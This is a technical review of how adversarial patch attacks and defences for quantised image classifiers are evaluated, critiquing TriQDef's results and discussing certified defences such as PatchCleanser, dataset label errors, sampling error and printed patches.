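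If the dataset is CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 74.53% at a limit of 0.03 is extraordinarily high. Gupta and Ajanthan trained a full-precision ResNet-18 in much the same way, and it was 48.7% accurate under PGD at almost the same limit. *MeanSparse*, by Amini and colleagues, reports that the CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench in 2024 was about 75%, achieved by a far larger network under AutoAttack, which is a harder test than 20 steps of PGD. Better entries may have appeared since, but an ordinary network with standard adversarial training shouldn't come close to the best results.

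The result would be even stranger if it were on ImageNet. Amini and colleagues put the record on that dataset at about 62%, with a limit of roughly 0.016, while the table has 75.30% at 0.015.

The small losses support the same conclusion. Doubling the limit lowers the adversarially trained full-precision network's accuracy by less than 1 point, and the whole attack lowers it by 3.7. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in Wang and colleagues' comparison lost 36 points under AutoAttack. Rounding can't be the cause in a full-precision network, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the attack. A mismatch between the pixel scales of the noise and the network's input, for example, would make the real changes much smaller than the stated limit. The attack wasn't completely broken, however, because it reduced the ordinary full-precision network's accuracy to 3.21%. None of this is direct evidence about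 QADT-R's patch results, but it is a reason to ask for independent attacks on them.

### What TriQDef has and hasn't faced

TriQDef needs an adaptive test more than most defences. Its penalties on similarity should hinder an attacker who makes a patch on one version of the network and uses it on another, but they needn't hinder an attacker who has the 4-bit version and optimises the patch directly on it. The 4-bit version's gradients may be usable even if they look nothing like the 32-bit version's.

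In the TriQDef paper, Guesmi and colleagues describe a procedure for "ablation studies and adaptive settings" that optimises patches against the defended network during training, using a new randomly drawn bit-width at each step. But they normally used patches made in advance at full precision. The paper has no table of results for the other procedure, or for gradient-based patches optimised on the finished TriQDef network at the bit-width under attack, so the low LaVAN and GAP success rates may show only that patches transfer poorly.

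PatchAttack comes closest to an adaptive test because it builds a patch for each image by querying a network. The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, of PatchAttack and LaVAN on CIFAR-10 for familiar patches.

| Defence and attack | 32-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBAT, LaVAN | 51.4 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 39.7 |
| PBAT, PatchAttack | 61.2 | 57.5 | 53.1 | 49.7 |
| TriQDef, LaVAN | 32.4 | 30.2 | 28.4 | 26.2 |
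| TriQDef, PatchAttack | 43.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 20.7 |

Against patch-based adversarial training (PBAT), PatchAttack beats LaVAN by about 10 points at every bit-width, as expected of an attack fitted to each image. Against TriQDef, it has this lead only at 32 bits. At 5 bits, its ASR drops by 18 points to below LaVAN's, and it remains lower at smaller bit-widths. The same reversal appears with unseen patches and on ImageNet.

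This could be a real effect of the defence. The low-bit versions of TriQDef might give a search program less information to guide it, although PBAT's low-bit networks have equally coarse numbers and show no such drop. The search may also have run out of queries, and the paper doesn't report the query limit.

It seems at least as plausible that the program queried the 32-bit network and the researchers then reused its patches at 5, 4 and 2 bits, since Guesmi and colleagues credit the defence with preventing "cross-bitwidth patch transfer" under PatchAttack. In that case, only the 43.2% comes from a direct attack, and the other three figures are transfer results. If PatchAttack's usual 10-point lead over LaVAN also held for a direct attack at 5 bits, TriQDef's ASR there would be about 40% instead of 25%, still well below PBAT's 57.5%.

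A convincing evaluation would attack the network at every bit-width a manufacturer might ship. For each version, it would use patches optimised on that version, patches transferred from the other four, and a query-based search with a stated number of queries. It would also enlarge the patch until accuracy fell to chance, to show that the attacks work.

### Proofs that cover every patch

Accuracy under even a good adaptive attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might lower it. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular image, no patch up to a stated size can change the network's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof holds, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

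The simplest proofs rely on counting votes. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a classifier that sees one narrow band of the image at a time. With bands 4 pixels wide, a CIFAR-10 image gives 32 bands (the last few wrap around the edge), and each casts one vote. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. If "cat" gets 25 votes and "dog" gets 7, the patch can at worst move 8 votes from cat to dog, and cat still wins by 17 to 15. The proof doesn't depend on the patch's pattern, so it also covers patterns that nobody has invented yet.

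PatchGuard, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2021, applies the same idea inside the network. Each internal feature depends on only a small window of the picture, so a small patch can corrupt only a few features. The defence then discards the region with suspiciously strong evidence for a class. But networks that use such small windows tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures.

PatchCleanser, from the same group, works with any classifier. It covers parts of the picture with grey masks, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. The classifier makes a prediction for each masked picture. If all the predictions agree, PatchCleanser outputs that class. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction differed from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If all these doubly masked pictures give the same class as that mask did alone, PatchCleanser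 outputs that class. If no mask passes this test, it outputs the majority class.

The proof requires only that the classifier label the clean picture correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, which researchers can check. When a mask hides the patch, the attacked picture is identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly.

- If the first predictions all agree, they agree with the prediction under M, which is correct.
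- If some other mask leads to a wrong class, adding M to it hides the patch and brings back the correct class. The second round is then not unanimous, and the program rejects the wrong class.
- If the majority is wrong, M is one of the dissenting masks. Every picture with M and a second mask gives the correct class, so M passes the test.

The program therefore gives the correct answer in every case.

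Using fewer masks makes the defence faster, but each mask has to be bigger. The table shows this trade-off for a 6 × 6 patch on a 32 × 32 image, the size used in the TriQDef tests.

| Masks | Size of each mask | Largest share hidden by two masks | Predictions if all agree | Predictions to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14 × 14 | 38% | 9 | 45 |
| 36 | 10 × 10 | 20% | 36 | 666 |
| 81 | 8 × 8 | 13% | 81 | 3,321 |
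| 729 | 6 × 6 | 7% | 729 | 266,085 |

A deployed system needs only the fourth column, plus a second round when the masks disagree. A camera chip that can classify at most 30 pictures a second would manage less than one a second with 36 masks. TriQDef adds no running time, but some uncertified defences are also slow. DiffPure, which tries to clean the picture with an image generator, takes between 5.6 and 17.1 seconds per ImageNet picture, according to figures Guesmi and colleagues cite.

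Certified accuracy has risen a good deal. Levine and Feizi certified about 58% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 × 5 patches, with about 84% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% clean accuracy. Later work has mostly tried to improve training on masked images or reduce the computation needed. PatchCURE (2024), for example, does the latter by mixing narrow-view layers with ordinary ones.

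On CIFAR-10 at 32 bits, TriQDef's published ASR on unseen LaVAN patches implies a robust accuracy of 57.6%, almost the same as Levine and Feizi's 58%. The two aren't directly comparable, because TriQDef was tested against a somewhat larger patch and has higher clean accuracy. But Levine and Feizi's figure is guaranteed against every 5 × 5 patch, whereas a better attack could lower TriQDef's. The TriQDef paper compares the defence only with uncertified ones.

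PatchCleanser's basic proof assumes a single patch no larger than the stated size. It covers a deformed patch that fits inside the square, but it covers the separate patches that PatchAttack may use only if the designer adds masks for them. The 62.1% figure leaves more than a third of test pictures without a guarantee. A camera system can't check whether a new picture is protected, because the check requires the clean picture and its correct label.

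### Whether a proof survives quantisation

PatchCleanser's proof requires the classifier to always give the same prediction for the same picture. It doesn't depend on gradients or on the network's bit-width, so it can apply at 2 bits as well as at 32, and gradient masking can't inflate the result. But the guarantee holds for an image only if the network that will actually run classifies all 666 masked versions correctly. Rounding may make one of those predictions wrong, which removes the guarantee for that image. Certified accuracy measured at 32 bits is therefore weak evidence about the 4-bit version, and researchers have to measure it again.

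Simulated rounding may not match a real device's closely enough. *AERIAL* also compared a simulated 8-bit network with the same network on a real device. Their accuracies on clean inputs differed by only 0.2 points, but their predictions differed on 2.6% of inputs. This mismatch would be negligible in an ordinary accuracy test, but it matters much more for a proof that needs hundreds of correct predictions per picture, particularly for pictures near the boundary between two classes. It is safest to check the condition on the device, or on software that reproduces the device's integer arithmetic exactly.

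Defences like PatchGuard need more care when quantised, because their proof assumes that a patch affects only nearby features. Some forms of dynamic quantisation can break this assumption, because they choose the scale for each picture from its largest activation. If a patch produces an activation 20 times larger than any other, then at 4 bits all the others round to zero, including those far from the patch. Fixing the scales in advance, as TriQDef's quantisers do, avoids this.

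Random precision breaks the proof's assumption that the classifier is consistent, because under Double-Win Quant the same image can get one answer at 8 bits and another at 4. The designer could restore the proof by using one bit-width for all the masks on an image and checking the condition at every bit-width the network might draw. The certified accuracy would then count only the images that pass at all of them, so it could be no higher than at the worst single bit-width.

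## What CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can and cannot show

Every accuracy in this field, certified or not, is measured on one fixed set of test images. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in ways that change an attack success rate (ASR) even without a defence, and both contain errors. Both test sets are also finite, so a small difference between two rates may be due to chance.

### Image size, classes and patch area

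| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input size | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 10% | 0.1% |
| Images available for testing | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Patch in the TriQDef tests | 6 × 6 | 50 × 50 or 64 × 64 |
| Share of the image covered | 3.5% | 5.0% or 8.2% |
| Colour values the attacker controls | 108 | 7,500 or 12,288 |

The number of classes affects how high an ASR a patch can easily reach. Suppose a patch makes a network answer "lorry" for every picture. On CIFAR-10 the network is still right about the lorries, so its accuracy is 10%. If its clean accuracy was 89.4%, the ASR, measured as the relative fall in accuracy, is 88.8%. On ImageNet the same kind of patch reduces accuracy to 0.1%, so the ASR is almost 100%.

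In 2024, Guesmi and colleagues measured ASRs of 83% to 89% for 6 × 6 LaVAN patches on five undefended 32-bit CIFAR-10 networks, and 96% to nearly 100% on two ImageNet ResNets. Part of that gap may be arithmetic. (A patch can pass the 88.8% mark if it also makes the network miss the lorries, as the 12 × 12 patches must have done when they reached 95.6%.)

ImageNet's classes are also much more similar to one another than CIFAR-10's. More than a hundred are dog breeds, and confusing two terrier breeds counts as much as mistaking a dog for a lorry.

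The effect of image size is harder to isolate, because the two datasets also differ in content. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and trained separate networks at each size. From the smallest size to the largest, the change to an image needed for a 90% ASR against the most robust network, measured as mean squared error, fell by a factor of about 6 for pictures of food and more than 20 for AI-generated images.

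Those attacks spread faint changes over the whole image. A patch attacker also controls far more pixel values in a larger image, so the same trend seems likely for patches, but the experiment doesn't test it.

### Two patch sizes for the same results

Guesmi and colleagues labelled their ImageNet patches 64 × 64 in the 2025 preprint of the TriQDef paper and 50 × 50 in the ICLR version, but reported the same LaVAN success rates in both. A 64 × 64 patch covers 64% more area than a 50 × 50 patch, so the two labels describe quite different attacks.

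The 2024 results support the larger size, at least for the undefended networks. The TriQDef paper's figures for an undefended ResNet-18, from 99.93% at 32 bits to 55.42% at 2 bits, are the same ones Guesmi and colleagues reported earlier at a noise percentage of 0.08. If 0.08 is the share of the image covered, the patch is about 63 × 63 pixels. Even their smallest setting, 0.06, would give a patch of about 55 × 55.

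If TriQDef and the undefended networks both faced 64 × 64 patches, TriQDef withstood a larger patch than the ICLR paper claims, and the wrong label understates its robustness. If TriQDef faced 50 × 50 patches and the undefended networks faced 64 × 64 ones, the comparison favours the defence. Raising the noise percentage from 0.06 to 0.10 added 14 points to the ASR on the undefended 2-bit ResNet-18, so patch size could matter a good deal. The main table is also inconsistent with the text, because its caption gives a single LaVAN patch size per dataset while the text describes the rates as averages over several sizes.

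A dataset label also seems to have changed between the preprint and the ICLR version. In the preprint, Guesmi and colleagues tested PatchAttack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with 9,500 queries and patches covering 6% of the image. They report success rates against TriQDef of 43.20% at 32 bits and 25.40% at 5 bits. The ICLR version lists 43.2% and 25.4% under CIFAR-10, and 47.2% and 30.5% under ImageNet.

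The preprint also confirms that the 25.4% is a transfer result, because Guesmi and colleagues built those patches on a full-precision network.

### Checking a protocol against a known score

Readers can learn something about how a test was run from its clean accuracy, because so many researchers have trained the same networks on these datasets. PyTorch, a widely used software library, distributes a standard ResNet-34 with a top-1 accuracy of 73.3% on ImageNet's validation images, which counts only the network's first answer. Its top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as right if the correct class is among the five highest scores, is 91.4%.

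Guesmi and colleagues report 85.2% for a full-precision ResNet-34 but don't say whether this is top-1 or top-5 accuracy. It is 12 points above the reference top-1 score and 6 points below the reference top-5 score.

- They used a subset of the classes. Kang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 86.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, so a figure in the mid-80s would be unremarkable there.
- They measured top-5 accuracy on a network that had trained less well than the standard one.
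- The figures belong to another experiment, since TriQDef's also appear in the appendix under CIFAR-10.
- Something else differed, such as extra training data, or test images that the network had already seen in training.

The published numbers aren't enough to tell which is right, but the answer affects what the ASR means. Under top-5 scoring, an untargeted patch succeeds only if it pushes the correct class out of the first five places, so the untargeted ASR is lower than under top-1. Targeted ASR is higher under top-5, as it was on GoogLeNet. Having fewer classes probably also lowers untargeted ASR, because fewer wrong classes are close to the correct one.

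The paper's own results may still be comparable with each other, since the undefended and PBAT networks have similarly high accuracies and were presumably tested the same way. These results can't safely be compared with ImageNet results from other papers. Pintor and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining clean accuracy, robust accuracy and targeted success separately for the top one, five and ten answers.

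By contrast, the CIFAR-10 figure is too low. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced these networks, reported an error of 6.97% for ResNet-56, or 93.0% accuracy. Guesmi and colleagues report 89.4%, which is below even the original 91.3% for the much smaller ResNet-20.

The gap of 3.6 points is too large to be chance on 10,000 images, and the training recipes look almost the same. Both start with a learning rate of 0.1, divide it by ten halfway through and again at three-quarters, and use batches of 128 images. He and colleagues also shifted and flipped the training pictures at random, and leaving this out could lower accuracy by several points. The gap could also come from a smaller training set, a different version of the architecture or a fault in the code. Training without random shifts might also make a network more sensitive to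 where a patch sits, which could affect the ASR.

Before measuring any attack, anyone repeating the work can check the test code by running a public model through it. If PyTorch's ResNet-34 doesn't score about 73.3%, the test differs from the standard one, and the researcher can find out why.

### Errors in the test sets

A wrong label can cause a correct prediction to be counted as an error. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used trained models to flag suspicious labels and asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, and they confirmed 54 errors among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, about 0.5%.

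About 6% of ImageNet images and 0.5% of CIFAR-10 images are mislabelled. If ASR is the error on all attacked images, these count as successful attacks even against a network that recognises every object with or without a patch. Counting only images where the network's prediction matched the label before the attack excludes them and lowers that network's ASR to zero.

Wrong labels can also affect which network looks better. Northcutt and colleagues found that, with corrected ImageNet labels, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the originally mislabelled images became just 6% more prevalent. That result concerns clean accuracy, but label errors could also change which of two patch defences ranks higher when they differ by only a point or two.

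A second problem is that many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one label. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels that allow more than one answer, and kept 46,837 of the 50,000 images. By then, some models predicted the new labels better than the original labels did. If a photograph labelled "desk" also shows a laptop, and a patch changes the network's answer from "desk" to "laptop", the attack counts as a success even though both answers are correct. This raises the ASR even when researchers count only images the network first classified correctly, which is the usual remedy for wrong labels.

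CIFAR-10's main flaw is that some of its test images repeat training images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of test images have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A network has practically seen these images before, and with patch-based adversarial training it may even have seen them with patches on, so they are probably harder to attack. This would lower the ASR, but it can't lower it by much. Even if no duplicate was ever fooled, a measured ASR of 30% would mean a rate of 30 ÷ 0.967, or 31.0%, on the remaining images.

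An attack can also make a correctly labelled picture ambiguous. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined this for faint noise on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network correctly classified about 74% of images under AutoAttack. They estimated from a small test with people that human accuracy on such images levels off near 90%, because the noise had made some pictures hard for anyone to recognise. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target, and about 10 points of the error may come from the pictures rather than the network.

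The 10% doesn't apply to patches, which leave most of the image untouched. The grey-square control detects some of the cases in which a patch hides the object. Showing the patched images to people would identify the rest, and a few hundred images would be enough for a rough estimate.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a different set of photographs would give a slightly different ASR. If the true rate is p and the test uses n independent images, 95% of measurements fall within about

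1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

of it. At an ASR of 30%, the margins are these.

| Images counted | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 |

Here n is the number of images in the denominator. If that includes only images the network classified correctly before the attack, n falls from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images to 7,580 for a 2-bit network with 75.8% clean accuracy, and the margin widens to ±1.0 percentage points.

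Pasting several patches onto each photograph makes the measured attack success rate less precise than the number of patched pictures suggests. Pintor and colleagues have 50,000 patched pictures but only 5,000 photographs. A photograph that is easy to attack with one patch is probably easy to attack with the others, so the margin of error from sampling photographs is between ±0.4 and ±1.3 percentage points.

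TriQDef's smallest generalisation gaps are about as large as the sampling error. At 2 bits on CIFAR-10, for example, the attack success rate is 26.2% for familiar LaVAN patches and 27.3% for unseen ones, a gap of 1.1 points. If each rate came from a separate set of 10,000 images, the margin of error on that gap would be ±1.2 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 2.3 points.

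More likely, both rates come from the same test images, and then it matters how many of those images both patches succeed on. A difference of 1.1 points on 10,000 images means that the unseen patch fools the model on 110 more images than the familiar one, but that overlap can be large or small.

| Fooled only by the unseen patch | Fooled only by the familiar patch | Margin on the 1.1-point difference |
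|---|---|---|
| 210 | 100 | ±0.3 |
| 1,210 | 1,100 | ±0.9 |
| 2,015 | 1,905 | ±1.2 |

In the first row, the two patches fool the model on nearly the same images, and the gap between their success rates is clearly more than sampling error. In the last row, the patches succeed independently, and the gap could be chance. The two published rates are equally consistent with all three rows. A list of the images on which each patch succeeded would show which row applies, and researchers could publish one with almost no extra work.

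### Variation between training runs and between patches

The margins so far are for one trained network and one optimised patch. Retraining the network or re-optimising the patch from a new random start would change the ASR somewhat, and a larger test set would not reduce this variation.

Clean accuracy can vary very little between training runs. When He and colleagues trained their 110-layer CIFAR-10 network five times, the standard deviation of its error was 0.16 percentage points. ASR probably varies more, because it depends on how the network behaves on images designed to fool it. Guesmi and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for TriQDef, and they don't give the number of test images.

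But their own papers contain two accidental checks, and neither is reassuring. The first is an undefended AlexNet attacked with 6 × 6 LaVAN patches on CIFAR-10. Its ASR is 82.9% at 32 bits and 73.5% at 2 bits in the 2024 paper, but about 6 points higher in the TriQDef paper, at 89.0% and 79.2%. The two papers may not have used the same network, because AlexNet was designed for larger images and has to be adapted to CIFAR-10.

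The second check uses an undefended 8-bit ResNet-20, also from the 2024 paper. A 6 × 6 LaVAN patch has an ASR of 83.7% in one table, and a 10 × 10 patch has 57.5% in another. The larger patch should have a higher ASR, but its ASR is far lower. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the tests probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't report. Both cases show that ASRs from nominally similar set-ups can differ by much more than the sampling margin.

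Suppose, for illustration, that attack success rates vary across new patches of the same kind with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between one familiar patch and one unseen patch then has a margin of ±2.8 points, even with unlimited test images. Averaging over 20 familiar and 20 unseen patches would reduce this to ±0.6. The TriQDef rates are averages over an unstated number of settings, so their margin could be near either figure. A gap of 1.1 points is consistent with no loss of protection or with a loss of a few points.

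The comparison between defences is much safer. If retraining moved each ASR by a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two defences trained once each would have a margin of ±5.5 points. TriQDef's lead over PBAT on unseen LaVAN patches at 2 bits is 38 points, so the variation would have to be many times larger to erase it.

CIFAR-10 is most useful for repeated training. At the speed Guesmi and colleagues report for TriQDef, 1,490 images a second, 200 epochs take a little under two hours on one graphics processor, so five runs take less than ten hours. On ImageNet, 120 epochs at 610 images a second take about 70 hours, so five runs take about two weeks. It is reasonable to measure the variation between runs on CIFAR-10 with many runs and check it on ImageNet with two or three, although the variation may differ between the two datasets.

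### Whether a ranking on one dataset holds on another

TriQDef has the lowest ASR of the three defences under all four attacks on both datasets, but the order of the other two varies. The table gives their ASRs (%) on unseen patches at 2 bits, from the TriQDef paper.

| Attack | PBAT, CIFAR-10 | DWQ, CIFAR-10 | PBAT, ImageNet | DWQ, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 65.3 | 76.3 | 64.6 | 60.2 |
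| GAP | 63.2 | 72.3 | 62.1 | 58.2 |
| PatchAttack | 70.1 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 61.5 |
| DPR | 68.4 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 70.2 |

PBAT is better than Double-Win Quant (DWQ) by 7 to 11 points under all four attacks on CIFAR-10, but DWQ is better under three of them on ImageNet. The ranking also reverses for those three attacks at 4 and 5 bits. Someone choosing from the CIFAR-10 results alone would have picked the weaker defence for ImageNet.

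A likely reason is that rounding alone weakens transferred patches much more on ImageNet, as seen in the tests on undefended networks, and DWQ benefits from this too. But the network also changes from ResNet-56 to ResNet-34, and the doubts about how the baseline figures were assembled apply here too. The reversal is therefore good evidence that a ranking can change, but weaker evidence of why it changed.

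Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues offer a cleaner test, because they ran the same four architectures with the same defences on three datasets. The most robust combination differed by task. On photographs of seeds and of food, it was nearly always a ResNet-50 with adversarial training.

Which defence was more robust also depended on resolution for AI-generated images, where the task is to name the program that made each picture. At 64 × 64, an adversarially trained MobileNet withstood about three times as much change to the image as a JPEG-compressed-input classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image model. At 400 × 400, the CLIP classifier withstood about 15 times as much as the MobileNet. These attacks again used faint noise, so they don't show how often patch rankings fail, but they suggest that a ranking at 32 × 32 may not hold at 224 × 224.

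ImageNet-Patch, a set of ready-made patches from Pintor and colleagues, makes it easy to compare many networks on the same attack. Among the groups they examined closely, networks trained on much more data than ImageNet had the best accuracy both with and without patches. Networks trained on artificially altered images were less consistent, with accuracy losses ranging from modest to severe. Pintor and colleagues present the result as a fast first check, which seems the right use for it.

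The patches come from AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, so a network can do well simply by being unlike those three.

ImageNet-Patch can't be used to compare results across the two datasets either, because its 50 × 50 patch is larger than an entire CIFAR-10 image. The closest CIFAR-10 equivalent by share of the image is a 7 × 7 patch, which covers 4.8%. A fair comparison would use patches that cover the same share of the image on both datasets, and would attack the same architecture with the same goal. It would also need to report the difference between each ASR and the ASR of a network that predicts the same class for every image.

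### From pasted patches to printed ones

Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually paste the patch in digitally, so each of its pixels replaces exactly one pixel of the photograph. A printed patch is photographed and resized before it reaches the network. The printer can't reproduce every colour, and the lighting may change the others. The patch's printed pixels also won't line up with the camera's pixels, so neighbouring colours blend.

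Blending probably matters most at CIFAR-10's resolution. If a 32 × 32 picture shows a scene 4 metres wide, each pixel covers 12.5 cm, and a 6 × 6 patch is a poster 75 cm across made of 36 coloured squares. Moving the poster by 6 cm shifts it about half a pixel and mixes every square with its neighbour. At 224 × 224, each pixel covers less than 2 cm and a 50 × 50 patch is about 90 cm across, so an attacker can use blocks of colour several pixels wide, which survive some blurring. Optimising over rotations and shifts, as Pintor and colleagues did, prepares a patch for some of this blending, but not for the effects of printing or lighting.

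The evidence that digital results predict physical ones is weak. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic test called *REAP* from street photographs with over 14,000 traffic signs, fitting each patch to the angle and lighting of its sign. Success on simpler digital simulations didn't predict success under these conditions, and the attacks looked less dangerous than earlier work had suggested. REAP's patches are still digital, and it tests programs that find and label signs in a larger scene rather than classify a whole picture. But photographing a real patch with any camera would also change how it looks through angle and lighting.

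Even if attacks succeed less often in the physical world, the defences may not rank in the same order as they do on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If printing has already destroyed an attack's fine patterns, a defence that works by disrupting them might not help, while one that handles large blocks of colour might keep its whole advantage.

A small project could test this. With 100 photographs of printed patches for each defence, the difference between ASRs of 27% and 65% would have a margin of error of about ±13 points. That is far too wide to detect TriQDef's 1.1-point gap between familiar and unseen patches, but narrow enough to show whether a 38-point lead over PBAT holds for printed patches.
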